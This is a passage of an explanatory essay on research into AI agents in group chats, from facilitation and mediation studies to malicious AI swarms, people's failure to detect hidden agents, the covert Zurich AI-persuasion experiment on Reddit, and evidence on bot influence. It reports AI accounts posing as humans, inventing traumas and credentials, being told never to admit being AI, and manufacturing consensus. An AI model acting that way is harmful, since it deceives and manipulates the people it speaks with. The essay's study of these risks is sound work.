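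Groups agreed on the right candidate more often with an agent (26 of 46, or 57%) than without one (15 of 46, or 33%). The figure with an agent was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The agent never saw the candidates' ratings, so it can't have improved decisions by hinting at the answer. This is the best evidence so far that an unprompted agent can help a group decide well.

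It is hard to tell why this agent succeeded where the one in the cities experiment didn't. It used a newer model, spoke only when it saw a need, and challenged early agreement. The groups were also smaller, and their task was easier in one important way. In the cities experiment, all five members started out favouring the same wrong option, whereas here each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three apparently favoured the right candidate from the start. The friends choosing a house are like the groups in the cities experiment, because none of them begins by defending the better option.

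Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate was a failure. Having an agent in the group more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a last holdout rather than from working out who was best. Persuading holdouts is useful when the majority is right, but it could also make a mistaken majority unanimous.

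An agent that argues the other side can help people who disagree with their group feel less alone. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with an AI devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior member doubted that the effort was worthwhile if the decision came out the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions and makes people want to keep using the agent, while too much wears them out. An AI can also invent an objection that nobody in the group holds, and answering it takes time that a member with a real objection might have used.

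Some groups may need little help. *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) tested a chatbot meant to improve deliberation among people trying to detect machine-written text, and found no significant overall effect on their performance. The chatbot contributed less as members did more of the moderating themselves. An AI facilitator should therefore consider how well the group is already doing when deciding whether to speak.

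### Mediating between simulated negotiators

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, studies agents for groups whose members want different things. It uses six training cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one, a drug company and a health insurer cannot agree on the price and terms of a new medicine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played all the negotiators, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored how far they agreed at each turn. Human annotators checked samples of this work. When they compared pairs of excerpts, they agreed with GPT-4.1 91% of the time about which showed more consensus.

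The researchers compared a generic mediator with a "socially intelligent" one, which looked for problems such as misunderstandings and anger, then chose a strategy from mediation theory. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, averaged over 30 conversations.

| Negotiators' style | No agent | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
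| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator did well with competing negotiators, who found it hardest to agree. Both mediators did worse than no mediator when negotiators avoided difficult topics. Those negotiators were settling the easy topics first, and a mediator that raised the hard ones may have spoiled a workable plan.

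*Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, a post for Microsoft by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, presents the gain among competing negotiators and suggests using the study's metrics as rewards to train agents for workplace software. That would bring back the problem of tuning on the wrong number. Agreement often fell just after a mediator intervened well, partly because the intervention brought hidden disagreements into the open. An agent rewarded for quick agreement would learn to leave those disagreements hidden, like the objection of the member who wanted Thursday but went along with Friday. Also rewarding the agent on the study's separate measure of how well a mediator addresses a group's problems could offset this, but a company would have to decide how much weight to give that measure.

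### Several weeks with the same agent

The groups of real people in the decision experiments met only once. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams on an undergraduate course at a large American university, using data from 48 students. In weekly sessions, each team chatted for about ten minutes while solving a problem with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study used TRAIL (Team Research and AI Integration Lab), a platform that lets researchers change an agent's role while keeping the rest of its behaviour constant. Alex spoke when the system detected certain conditions, without waiting for a student to ask, and TRAIL limited it to roughly 30% of the turns.

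The researchers randomly assigned each team one of two versions of Alex. In nine teams, the "Cognitive Agent" used what-if questions to challenge quick agreement and asked about people the team hadn't considered. In the other eight, the "Supportive Agent" invited silent members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had ignored. It wasn't allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

Students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". After each session, they answered three questions about whether their team members combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. The Supportive Agent's teams scored lower than the Cognitive Agent's teams at first but higher by the end. The students' use of positive words in their spoken reflections followed the same pattern. To estimate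 how often chance would produce a crossover this strong in the survey answers, the researchers shuffled the 17 teams' labels 10,000 times. It appeared in about 1.5% of the shuffles.

After one week, the Supportive Agent had lower helpfulness ratings than the other agent, and its teams had lower collaboration scores, so a one-week test would have been grounds for dropping it. By the last session analysed, its helpfulness ratings were still lower, but its teams scored higher on collaboration, which would have been a reason to keep it.

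One explanation is that repeated invitations gradually made it easier for quiet students to speak. Nixon and colleagues suggest another, that the teams bonded over having to put up with an unhelpful agent. The data also fit this explanation, because teams that rated the agent less helpful tended to improve most (a correlation of 0.64). There were too few teams to separate the two explanations.

A change to the agents might also have contributed. After the first session, the researchers loosened both agents' restrictions and altered how the agents decided when to speak. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because both agents changed together. But the change could have helped one role more than the other, and the crossover starts from the first session, before the change. The analysis also leaves out the third session, because of a technical fault, and the sixth, which had much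 longer instructions.

Every team in the study had an agent, so the study can show that one agent's teams improved relative to the other's, but not whether either set would have done better without one. Students in both sets used more words like "we" in their reflections as the weeks went by, as one would expect of people getting to know each other.

### What carries over to commercial agents

The evidence that agents can spread participation more evenly and draw out facts is fairly strong, because researchers counted messages and facts in the chat logs. The evidence for better collaboration is weaker because it rests largely on what members reported. In the cities experiment, most groups chose the wrong city and still felt successful. The crossover in the student teams could involve the same kind of mistake.

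Existing relationships could also change the results. Strangers writing a slogan have no history, but someone in a family chat may be quiet because of an argument two years ago. A bot that counts words can't distinguish that person from someone who is busy cooking. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their agent would perform among people who already know each other, or on decisions with no correct answer, which are most of the decisions friends and families make.

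The methods should transfer to products fairly easily. A company can copy a threshold for intervening, or have its AI message a quiet employee privately instead of naming them in front of the team. Cost is another attraction, since professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to Alsobay and colleagues. Few teams will pay that to choose a supplier, so the realistic choice for most groups is between an AI facilitator and none.

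The restraint of these agents is less likely to carry over to shared assistants. The facilitators in both hidden profile experiments knew nothing about the options and had no reason to prefer one. By contrast, Claude Tag, which Córdova and colleagues mention as an example of the shared assistants that organisations are adopting, brings its own findings to the discussion, and Wabi's assistant writes the options in its polls. These assistants' mistakes and preferences can therefore directly affect the decision.

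Researchers could also check a group's decision against a correct answer, at least in the hidden profile experiments, while a company mostly sees ratings and usage. In the student teams, helpfulness ratings rose and fell with how much Alex wrote in a session. A company that followed those ratings would make its agent talk more, even if the company had no interest in engagement for its own sake. Asking members for ratings a day later, rather than counting replies, might not avoid this.

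Testing agents under more commercial conditions is now much easier than it was for the early chatbot researchers. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform from Google DeepMind that lets researchers put people and AI agents into live group chats without writing code. In 12 months, 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants. Researchers could use it to begin comparing agents tuned on replies with agents tuned on members' ratings.

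The agents in these studies were built to help the groups do well, and the benefits of their methods depend on that goal. To draw out quiet members and challenge early agreement, an agent has to track who hasn't spoken and which way the group is leaning. An agent with a different goal could use the same information to invite only the quiet members likely to agree with it, and to play devil's advocate only when the group is about to choose something the agent's operator doesn't want.

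## The case that hidden agents are the main danger

People can discount what an AI posts in their chat, ask who runs it or mute it, but only if they know it is an AI. Some researchers therefore worry less about assistants like Claude in Slack than about hidden agents that pass as neighbours or fellow voters, particularly when one operator runs many of them.

Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues make this case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easier to catch.

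A swarm would first find communities worth influencing and learn how their members talk. Its accounts would join, use the local slang and post at irregular times. Once members were familiar with them, the accounts could start agreeing with one another on whatever the operator cares about. The operator could also test many wordings and keep the ones people respond to best. The same process filled the island chat with jabs, except that the operator may select for persuasion rather than replies.

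### Ten accounts, one opinion

Manufactured consensus works because people treat agreement as evidence, which is usually sensible. Suppose the residents of a large apartment building use a group chat to choose between two roofing firms, and ten accounts recommend the same one. To use invented numbers, assume a resident starts out thinking the firms are equally likely to be better, and that any neighbour picks the better firm 60% of the time. One recommendation raises the resident's confidence in that firm from 50% to 60%. Ten independent recommendations multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, to about 58 to 1, so the resident should be 98% confident.

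If one operator runs all ten accounts, the resident has heard one opinion ten times. If that operator is honest and as well informed as a typical neighbour, the resident should be 60% confident that the roofing firm is good, however many accounts recommend it. If the firm is paying the operator, the accounts would have recommended it whether it was good or bad, so the resident's confidence should stay at 50%.

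All ten messages could pass a fact-check of their claims about the firm and still deceive residents about how many people are speaking. If two real residents then endorse the firm because everyone else seems to like it, the count rises to twelve without any new evidence. A resident who had a bad experience with the firm may also decide not to argue with ten neighbours, so the swarm can exert normative as well as informational influence.

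Schroeder and colleagues base their forecast on argument rather than an experiment of their own. They combine separate findings about persuasive language models, coordination among agents and peer influence into a threat that nobody has measured as a whole. They call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims" that depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. Earlier bot campaigns often had no detectable effect on opinions, and they assume AI will remove the limits that held those campaigns back.

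There is better evidence that people are building the tools. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst cite a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said it disrupted in July 2024. They also cite Doublespeed, a company backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which advertises a way to coordinate thousands of social media accounts. Neither example shows how many people changed their minds.

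### Whether people can spot a hidden agent

The forecast requires agents that pass as human in conversation. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 786 adults recruited online. Each person joined a three-member group for a ten-minute text chat. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The groups ranked items for surviving in winter, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car, or invented a film plot. Everyone had a neutral pseudonym such as Kevin or Stuart, and the researchers revealed only afterwards that some teammates were AI.

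The agents spoke unprompted, but the timing of their messages was almost random. About every 25 seconds, an agent checked the chat and had a 50% chance of posting, which produced roughly 12 messages per session. It couldn't post more than three times in a row. Its instructions were to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being an AI.

Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They made 1,572 judgments in all.

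| | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI teammates (685 judgments) | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| Human teammates (887 judgments) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The 31.7% on its own says little about skill, since someone who called every teammate an AI would catch all the agents. Psychologists therefore use a sensitivity score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares the two rates in the first column. It assumes that each teammate gives an impression of being more or less like an AI, that these impressions form one bell curve for AIs and another for humans, and that people answer "AI" when an impression passes some threshold. The score is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

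d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of AI teammates that people called AI, and F is the share of human teammates that people called AI. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. With the figures from the table,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.317) − Φ⁻¹(0.276) ≈ −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

A score of 0 means that people can't tell humans from AIs. Someone with a score of 0.12 would be right about 52% of the time if they judged equal numbers of humans and AIs and had no bias towards either answer. Yan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so participants may have been slightly able to spot the agents. Even at the top of that range, they would be right only about 55% of the time. Leaving out the "not sure" answers raises the score only to about 0.13.

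People who knew more about AI were no better at identifying the agents. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but humans do both too. They also trusted supportive agents about as much as human teammates, with average ratings of 5.57 and 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Agents told to challenge the group averaged 4.87. A swarm that mostly agrees with the people around it might therefore arouse little distrust.

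Software could identify the agents from the same conversations. In 149 groups with two humans and one AI, a statistical model picked out the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", had a more varied vocabulary and wrote in a more positive tone. The model did just as well without timing information. But it was trained on labelled chats involving agents of the same design, and each group in the test contained exactly one AI. A platform looking for a swarm would have neither advantage, and the operator could rewrite the agents' instructions once the platform began catching them.

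Asking members to report suspected bots would be risky because they could accuse real people. Participants judged a teammate to be an AI 462 times, and in 245 of those cases (53%) the teammate was human. Expelling a teammate after each accusation would have removed more people than agents. The share of wrong accusations would probably be higher in an ordinary group with fewer agents. Schroeder and colleagues warn that bot operators could also use false accusations to discredit real people, and that some might welcome the discovery of their bots because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

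These participants were strangers who had no warning and only ten minutes together. A family would probably notice if an agent posing as a cousin couldn't remember last summer. Yan and colleagues also didn't test repeated encounters with such agents, which might make people better at spotting them or just more suspicious.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of hidden agents outside a laboratory took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies without telling the forum's members.

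Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model made from the author's posting history. The "community aligned" version used a model trained on earlier comments that won deltas. The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harm, and the accounts waited at least ten minutes before posting.

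Post authors awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones, compared with about 3% of comments by human users. The draft reports that no forum member said they suspected the comments were AI-generated. Reddit, however, had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service when the researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025.

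The moderators told members about the accounts on April 26, in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

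The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance to society justified breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

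The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. The university formally warned the principal investigator, though at first it defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they apologised and the draft went offline. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

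### What the Reddit data can and cannot show

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using a language model to label the tactics in each comment. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a past trauma. In 46%, it referred to someone else's identity, though this category is broad enough to include a mention of teenagers. About 75% of comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% claimed formal credentials.

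These accounts had no personal experience, so they had to invent it. One comment about democracy cited an invented career in tech and meetings with construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. In the apartment building, a hidden agent might say "they fixed my roof last year". An AI that everyone knows is an AI can't believably claim such experience, which is a strong reason to fear hidden agents more than labelled ones.

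Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93% of comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 73% conceded something. The forum requires direct replies to a post to challenge it, so the disagreement is unsurprising. They report that human comments on the forum rely much less on claims of authority, but they base this comparison on earlier studies, not on human replies in the same threads. They checked the identity labels on a sample of 100 comments and found no systematic errors, but relied on an earlier validation for the authority labels.

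The archived comments show what the accounts wrote, but not which tactics changed anyone's mind. The release doesn't record which model or version of the system produced each comment, so it can't be used to compare the personalised version with the generic one. The draft's delta rates are also weak evidence that AI persuades more than people do. Human users chose which posts to answer, while the system filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted and counted only 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticises the study for not controlling for trolls, other bots or how the reward system works. Deltas are also awarded publicly in a forum that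 encourages them, and nobody checked what the posters believed a week later.

The comparison among the three versions is more reliable because the system assigned posts to them at random. The personalised version did not clearly outperform the generic one. The version trained to sound like the community did worse, but it also used a different model, which could explain its lower score. These results are some evidence against the idea that tailoring messages and blending in make hidden agents more persuasive.

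The experiment also didn't test manufactured consensus. The 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost every thread contained just one. Ten hidden agents agreeing in the same thread could be much more persuasive than one, or much easier to notice.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the randomised comparison with humans that the Reddit study lacked. The researchers assigned people in the UK to discuss a policy issue with either an AI or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent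 at human speed, it no longer out-persuaded the coached debaters.

A hidden agent has to keep to roughly those limits, because a neighbour who replies within a second in 300 words will attract attention. It would then lose its advantage over the best human persuaders but still argue about as well as a coached debater. Few residents' chats include a coached debater, and an operator could afford to run ten such agents. However, the tested conversations were one-to-one, so there were no other members to object.

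### Why labels may not be enough

People who worry more about official assistants reply that hidden agents are the smaller threat because they reach fewer groups. A hidden operator has to get accounts into each group, while a platform can add a labelled assistant to all of them with one update. Suppose a swarm enters 1,000 groups and changes a decision in 20% of them, or 200 decisions. An assistant that enters 10 million groups and changes a decision in 0.1% of them would change 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the gap in reach is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views.

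Knowing that a speaker is an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which everyone talked to ChatGPT, but researchers told some participants it was a human expert or a layperson. The conversations made people less certain of false or unsupported beliefs whatever they had been told. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that arguments people might tune out from a human can even seem more credible from an AI. Neither source compares a labelled agent with a hidden one in a group chat, so the claim that groups would trust the labelled one more is plausible but untested.

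A labelled agent can also reply quickly and at length, which a hidden agent must avoid to pass as human. In a group, though, long replies might annoy people more than they persuade them.

Labelled agents can also make different groups' opinions less independent. If a resident's building chat, family chat and work channel all use the same assistant, and it recommends the same roofing firm in each, the resident may feel that three groups have reached the same conclusion. The resident can tell from the label that an AI spoke, but not that the three groups' opinions share a source or whether the firm paid for the recommendation. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules aren't enough, and call for independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

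Such audits are much easier when everyone knows which agent to examine. Researchers can test a company's assistant, reporters can ask the company about it, and annoyed groups can turn it off. The members of r/ChangeMyView learned about the hidden accounts only because the researchers who ran them told the moderators. A paid operator would have no reason to do that.

Which danger is greater also depends on how people join a group. Six friends would notice a stranger in their island chat, so the assistant built into the app is the greater risk to them. A swarm can much more easily enter a residents' chat with a public invitation link, or the large WhatsApp groups that political campaigns use in countries such as India and Brazil. Schroeder and colleagues expect distrust of public platforms to push more people into private groups, which would give swarm operators more reason to try to enter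 those too.

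## The case that bots move people less than feared

Warnings about hidden automated accounts are at least ten years old. In 2016, bots appeared to be writing about a fifth of the tweets on the American presidential election, and later reports of Russian accounts posing as Americans added to the alarm. Researchers then looked for changes in the attitudes or votes of people who had seen the Russian accounts, and detected none. Sceptics see this record as a reason to doubt forecasts about AI in group chats until someone measures an effect on people.

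Their argument depends on distinguishing between how much bots post, how many people see the posts, and whether the posts change what anyone thinks or does. In the residents' chat, an operator could post ten recommendations for a roofing firm. If only two residents read them, and both had already chosen that firm, the posts did not change anyone's choice.

### What the early studies counted

In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), Bessi and Ferrara used detection software to estimate how many accounts tweeting about the election were bots. According to USC Viterbi, Ferrara's engineering school, they analysed 20 million tweets from the five weeks to October 21. Bots made up about 400,000 of the 2.8 million accounts (nearly 15%) and wrote 3.8 million of the tweets (19%). These figures measure how much the bots posted, not whether they influenced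 anyone.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) came closer to measuring an effect. The team collected nearly 14 million tweets linking to articles from 120 sources that routinely published false or misleading news. In a sample of accounts that shared such links, 6% looked like bots, and they had posted 31% of the tweets. Bots were especially active in the first seconds after an article appeared, and they often tagged people with many followers. For example, one account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal votes.

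People retweeted the bots' links as much as links from other people, so the bots clearly reached an audience, but someone who retweets a story may have believed it already. Shao and colleagues also found that when bots shared more, humans shared disproportionately more. Bots could have set off the human sharing, or a sensational story could have attracted both. The most influential accounts in the network were unlikely to be bots.

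Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) studied Twitter around the Catalan independence referendum of October 1, 2017, in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*. They classified nearly one in three users as bots, which produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies. The bots concentrated on well-connected people, and some of the hashtags linking independence with fighting and shame came only from bots.

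Stella and colleagues concluded that bots exposed people to more inflammatory content and could worsen the conflict, but they didn't measure whether anyone became angrier as a result. The bots mostly passed on headlines and posts from prominent humans, and what they shared matched the tone people in each camp were already using. The mood on Twitter turned sharply negative on the day of the vote, but the violence in the streets that day could also explain the change.

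### How many of the bots were bots

All three studies relied on software to classify accounts as bots or humans. When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more humans than bots. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans will flag 450 bots and 950 humans.

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
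| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Humans | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged accounts (32%) are bots. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would estimate that 14% of accounts were bots, nearly three times the true share. The same detector would flag 10% of accounts even if none were bots.

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. Write π for the true share of bots, t for the share of bots that the detector catches and f for the share of humans that it wrongly flags. The share of accounts flagged is then

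q = πt + (1 − π)f, which gives π = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true 5%. Stella and colleagues reported test results that imply t = 99% and f = 12%. With those values, the formula lowers their estimate from about a third of users to about a quarter, which is still a large share.

The correction works only if the detector errs as often on new accounts as it did in testing. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, checked this for Botometer, the detector social scientists used most. They ran it every day for three months on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy for a person to classify, such as self-declared bots and members of the US Congress and the German parliament. The rest came from a set Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted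 the results as if 15% of accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer, a bot-detection tool. With a strict threshold taken from an earlier study, 41% of the accounts it flagged as bots belonged to humans. When the humans in the test were all German politicians, the figure was 76%. Most of the politicians it mistook for bots had not been tweeting. In one set of bots, 27% had scores that changed enough over three months to cross the threshold at least once. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that the fourth version performed better overall.

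These errors could make the counts too high or too low, so they don't show that bots were rarer than people thought. At that strict threshold, Botometer also missed about 80% of the bots, so it would have flagged only about 5% of accounts when the true share was 15%. For the Catalan referendum, a later study with a different detector classed about four in ten accounts as bots, compared with Stella's one in three. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), on a referendum in Chile, used strict criteria and found few bots.

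Errors in bot detection also affect studies of influence. If many accounts labelled as bots are very active people, researchers may attribute to bots what those people did. They may also miss a real effect of bots, because the mislabelled people dilute it.

### How many people saw the posts

In the later Catalan study, *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) analysed tweets about the referendum and France's 2018 Yellow Vest protests to see how much attention bots received. They separated unverified bots from ordinary users and from verified accounts that behaved somewhat like bots. Most of these verified accounts belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

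Verified accounts made up less than 1% of the total in each case, but each received far more retweets on average than a bot did. Bots retweeted others often but were retweeted only slightly more than ordinary people. That small advantage still counts against the sceptics' case, since it made a typical bot a little more visible than a typical citizen. Bots were also so numerous that together they interacted with more people than the verified accounts did.

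*A new sociology of humans and machines*, a 2024 review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, reports that 19% of Twitter interactions went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. It still concludes that bots significantly influence politics, partly because bots at the edge of the network target central users.

Retweets are only a rough guide to what people see. The best data on exposure concern the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation closely linked to the government that ran accounts posing as Americans. People wrote many of its posts, so this is evidence about accounts that hide who runs them more than about automation. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and recorded which posts could have appeared in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*,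 2023).

An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election, but most people's feeds contained very few. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the accounts mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

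### Whether anyone changed

Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. People with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their positions on eight policy issues no differently from other people, and didn't come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on Trump's vote was a drop of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

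For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, the data ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes the dramatic effects many people feared, but modest ones remain possible. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking worsened readers' feelings about the other political side by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of that size could have gone undetected here.

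Bail, Guay and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result with less data in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (2019). They used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats on Twitter, a month apart in late 2017, and found that interacting with the Russian accounts had no substantial effect on six outcomes, including feelings about the other party and the range of political accounts people followed. Those who interacted with the accounts tended to follow politics closely and to follow mostly people on their own side, so their views had little room to change.

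The main analysis included only 44 people who first encountered a Russian account between the surveys, compared with 1,106 who had encountered none. By a rough calculation, a comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, but would usually miss one half as large. Bail and colleagues also ran versions that included a larger number of exposed people, and the results didn't change.

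Neither study assigned exposure at random. Bail and colleagues write that the most valid design would be a field experiment that sends people troll-style messages, but they rule this out as highly unethical. Eady and colleagues note that their study covers one platform, and that an influence campaign can also work through public argument about the campaign itself. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, a study of the same agency, describes a working paper that did find changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian bots contacted them. Its authors treat this as a correlation.

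### Awards from a bot on Reddit

Giving people praise in an experiment is ethically easier than sending them troll messages. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards and recorded what they did next. The experiment ran from April 2025 to January 2026 in 12 general-interest forums, on subjects such as books and personal finance, and covered 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users.

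Software randomly assigned each contribution to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 contributions in each. In one condition, the user got nothing. In the other eight, the user received a badge that cost the researchers about a dollar, with a short private message. The message came either from an account that looked human or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". It gave one of four reasons for the award:

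- the user's clear reasoning
- the user's empathy
- the user's moral integrity
- a lottery that the post had won

Oda and colleagues expected the bot to have more influence when it cited logic or a lottery, and the apparent human to have more when it praised empathy or morals. They looked mainly at the 12 hours after each award.

None of the eight awards led people to post more often or write more than people who got no award. Recipients of the bot's lottery award posted less (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Their tone became less positive (p = 0.037), although only 545 users in the whole experiment wrote enough to measure tone. When the apparent human praised someone's morals, that person's later contributions drew more votes (p = 0.048). People were more likely to send a private reply, usually a thank-you, to the apparent human than to the bot.

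A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the award had no effect. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a real finding, but someone who compares eight useless awards with a control group has about a one in three chance of getting at least one p-value that low (1 − 0.95⁸). Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, but they reported uncorrected p-values because the null and negative results had surprised them.

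Under that method, the smallest of eight p-values must fall below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The drop in words has a p-value of 0.009, so it fails even if one corrects only for the eight comparisons on that outcome. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests. So the experiment gives weak evidence that a bot's lottery award discourages people, and no good evidence that any of the awards encouraged them.

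The experiment may also have been too small to detect a weak effect, given how erratically people post on Reddit. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and a larger sample found that awards increased people's contributions. Reddit has since rebuilt its award system, and halfway through the new experiment it changed how users receive award notifications, so many recipients may never have read the message.

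Oda and colleagues warn that users who resist simple manipulation may not resist "more sophisticated schemes that simulate human conversation." They had considered having GPT-4 post a public comment with each award, which would have let them test the effect on onlookers. The comments were generic and repetitive, so they left that test for another experiment. The group chats with hidden agents run by Yan and colleagues showed that later models write much more convincingly.

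### When unprompted replies changed behaviour

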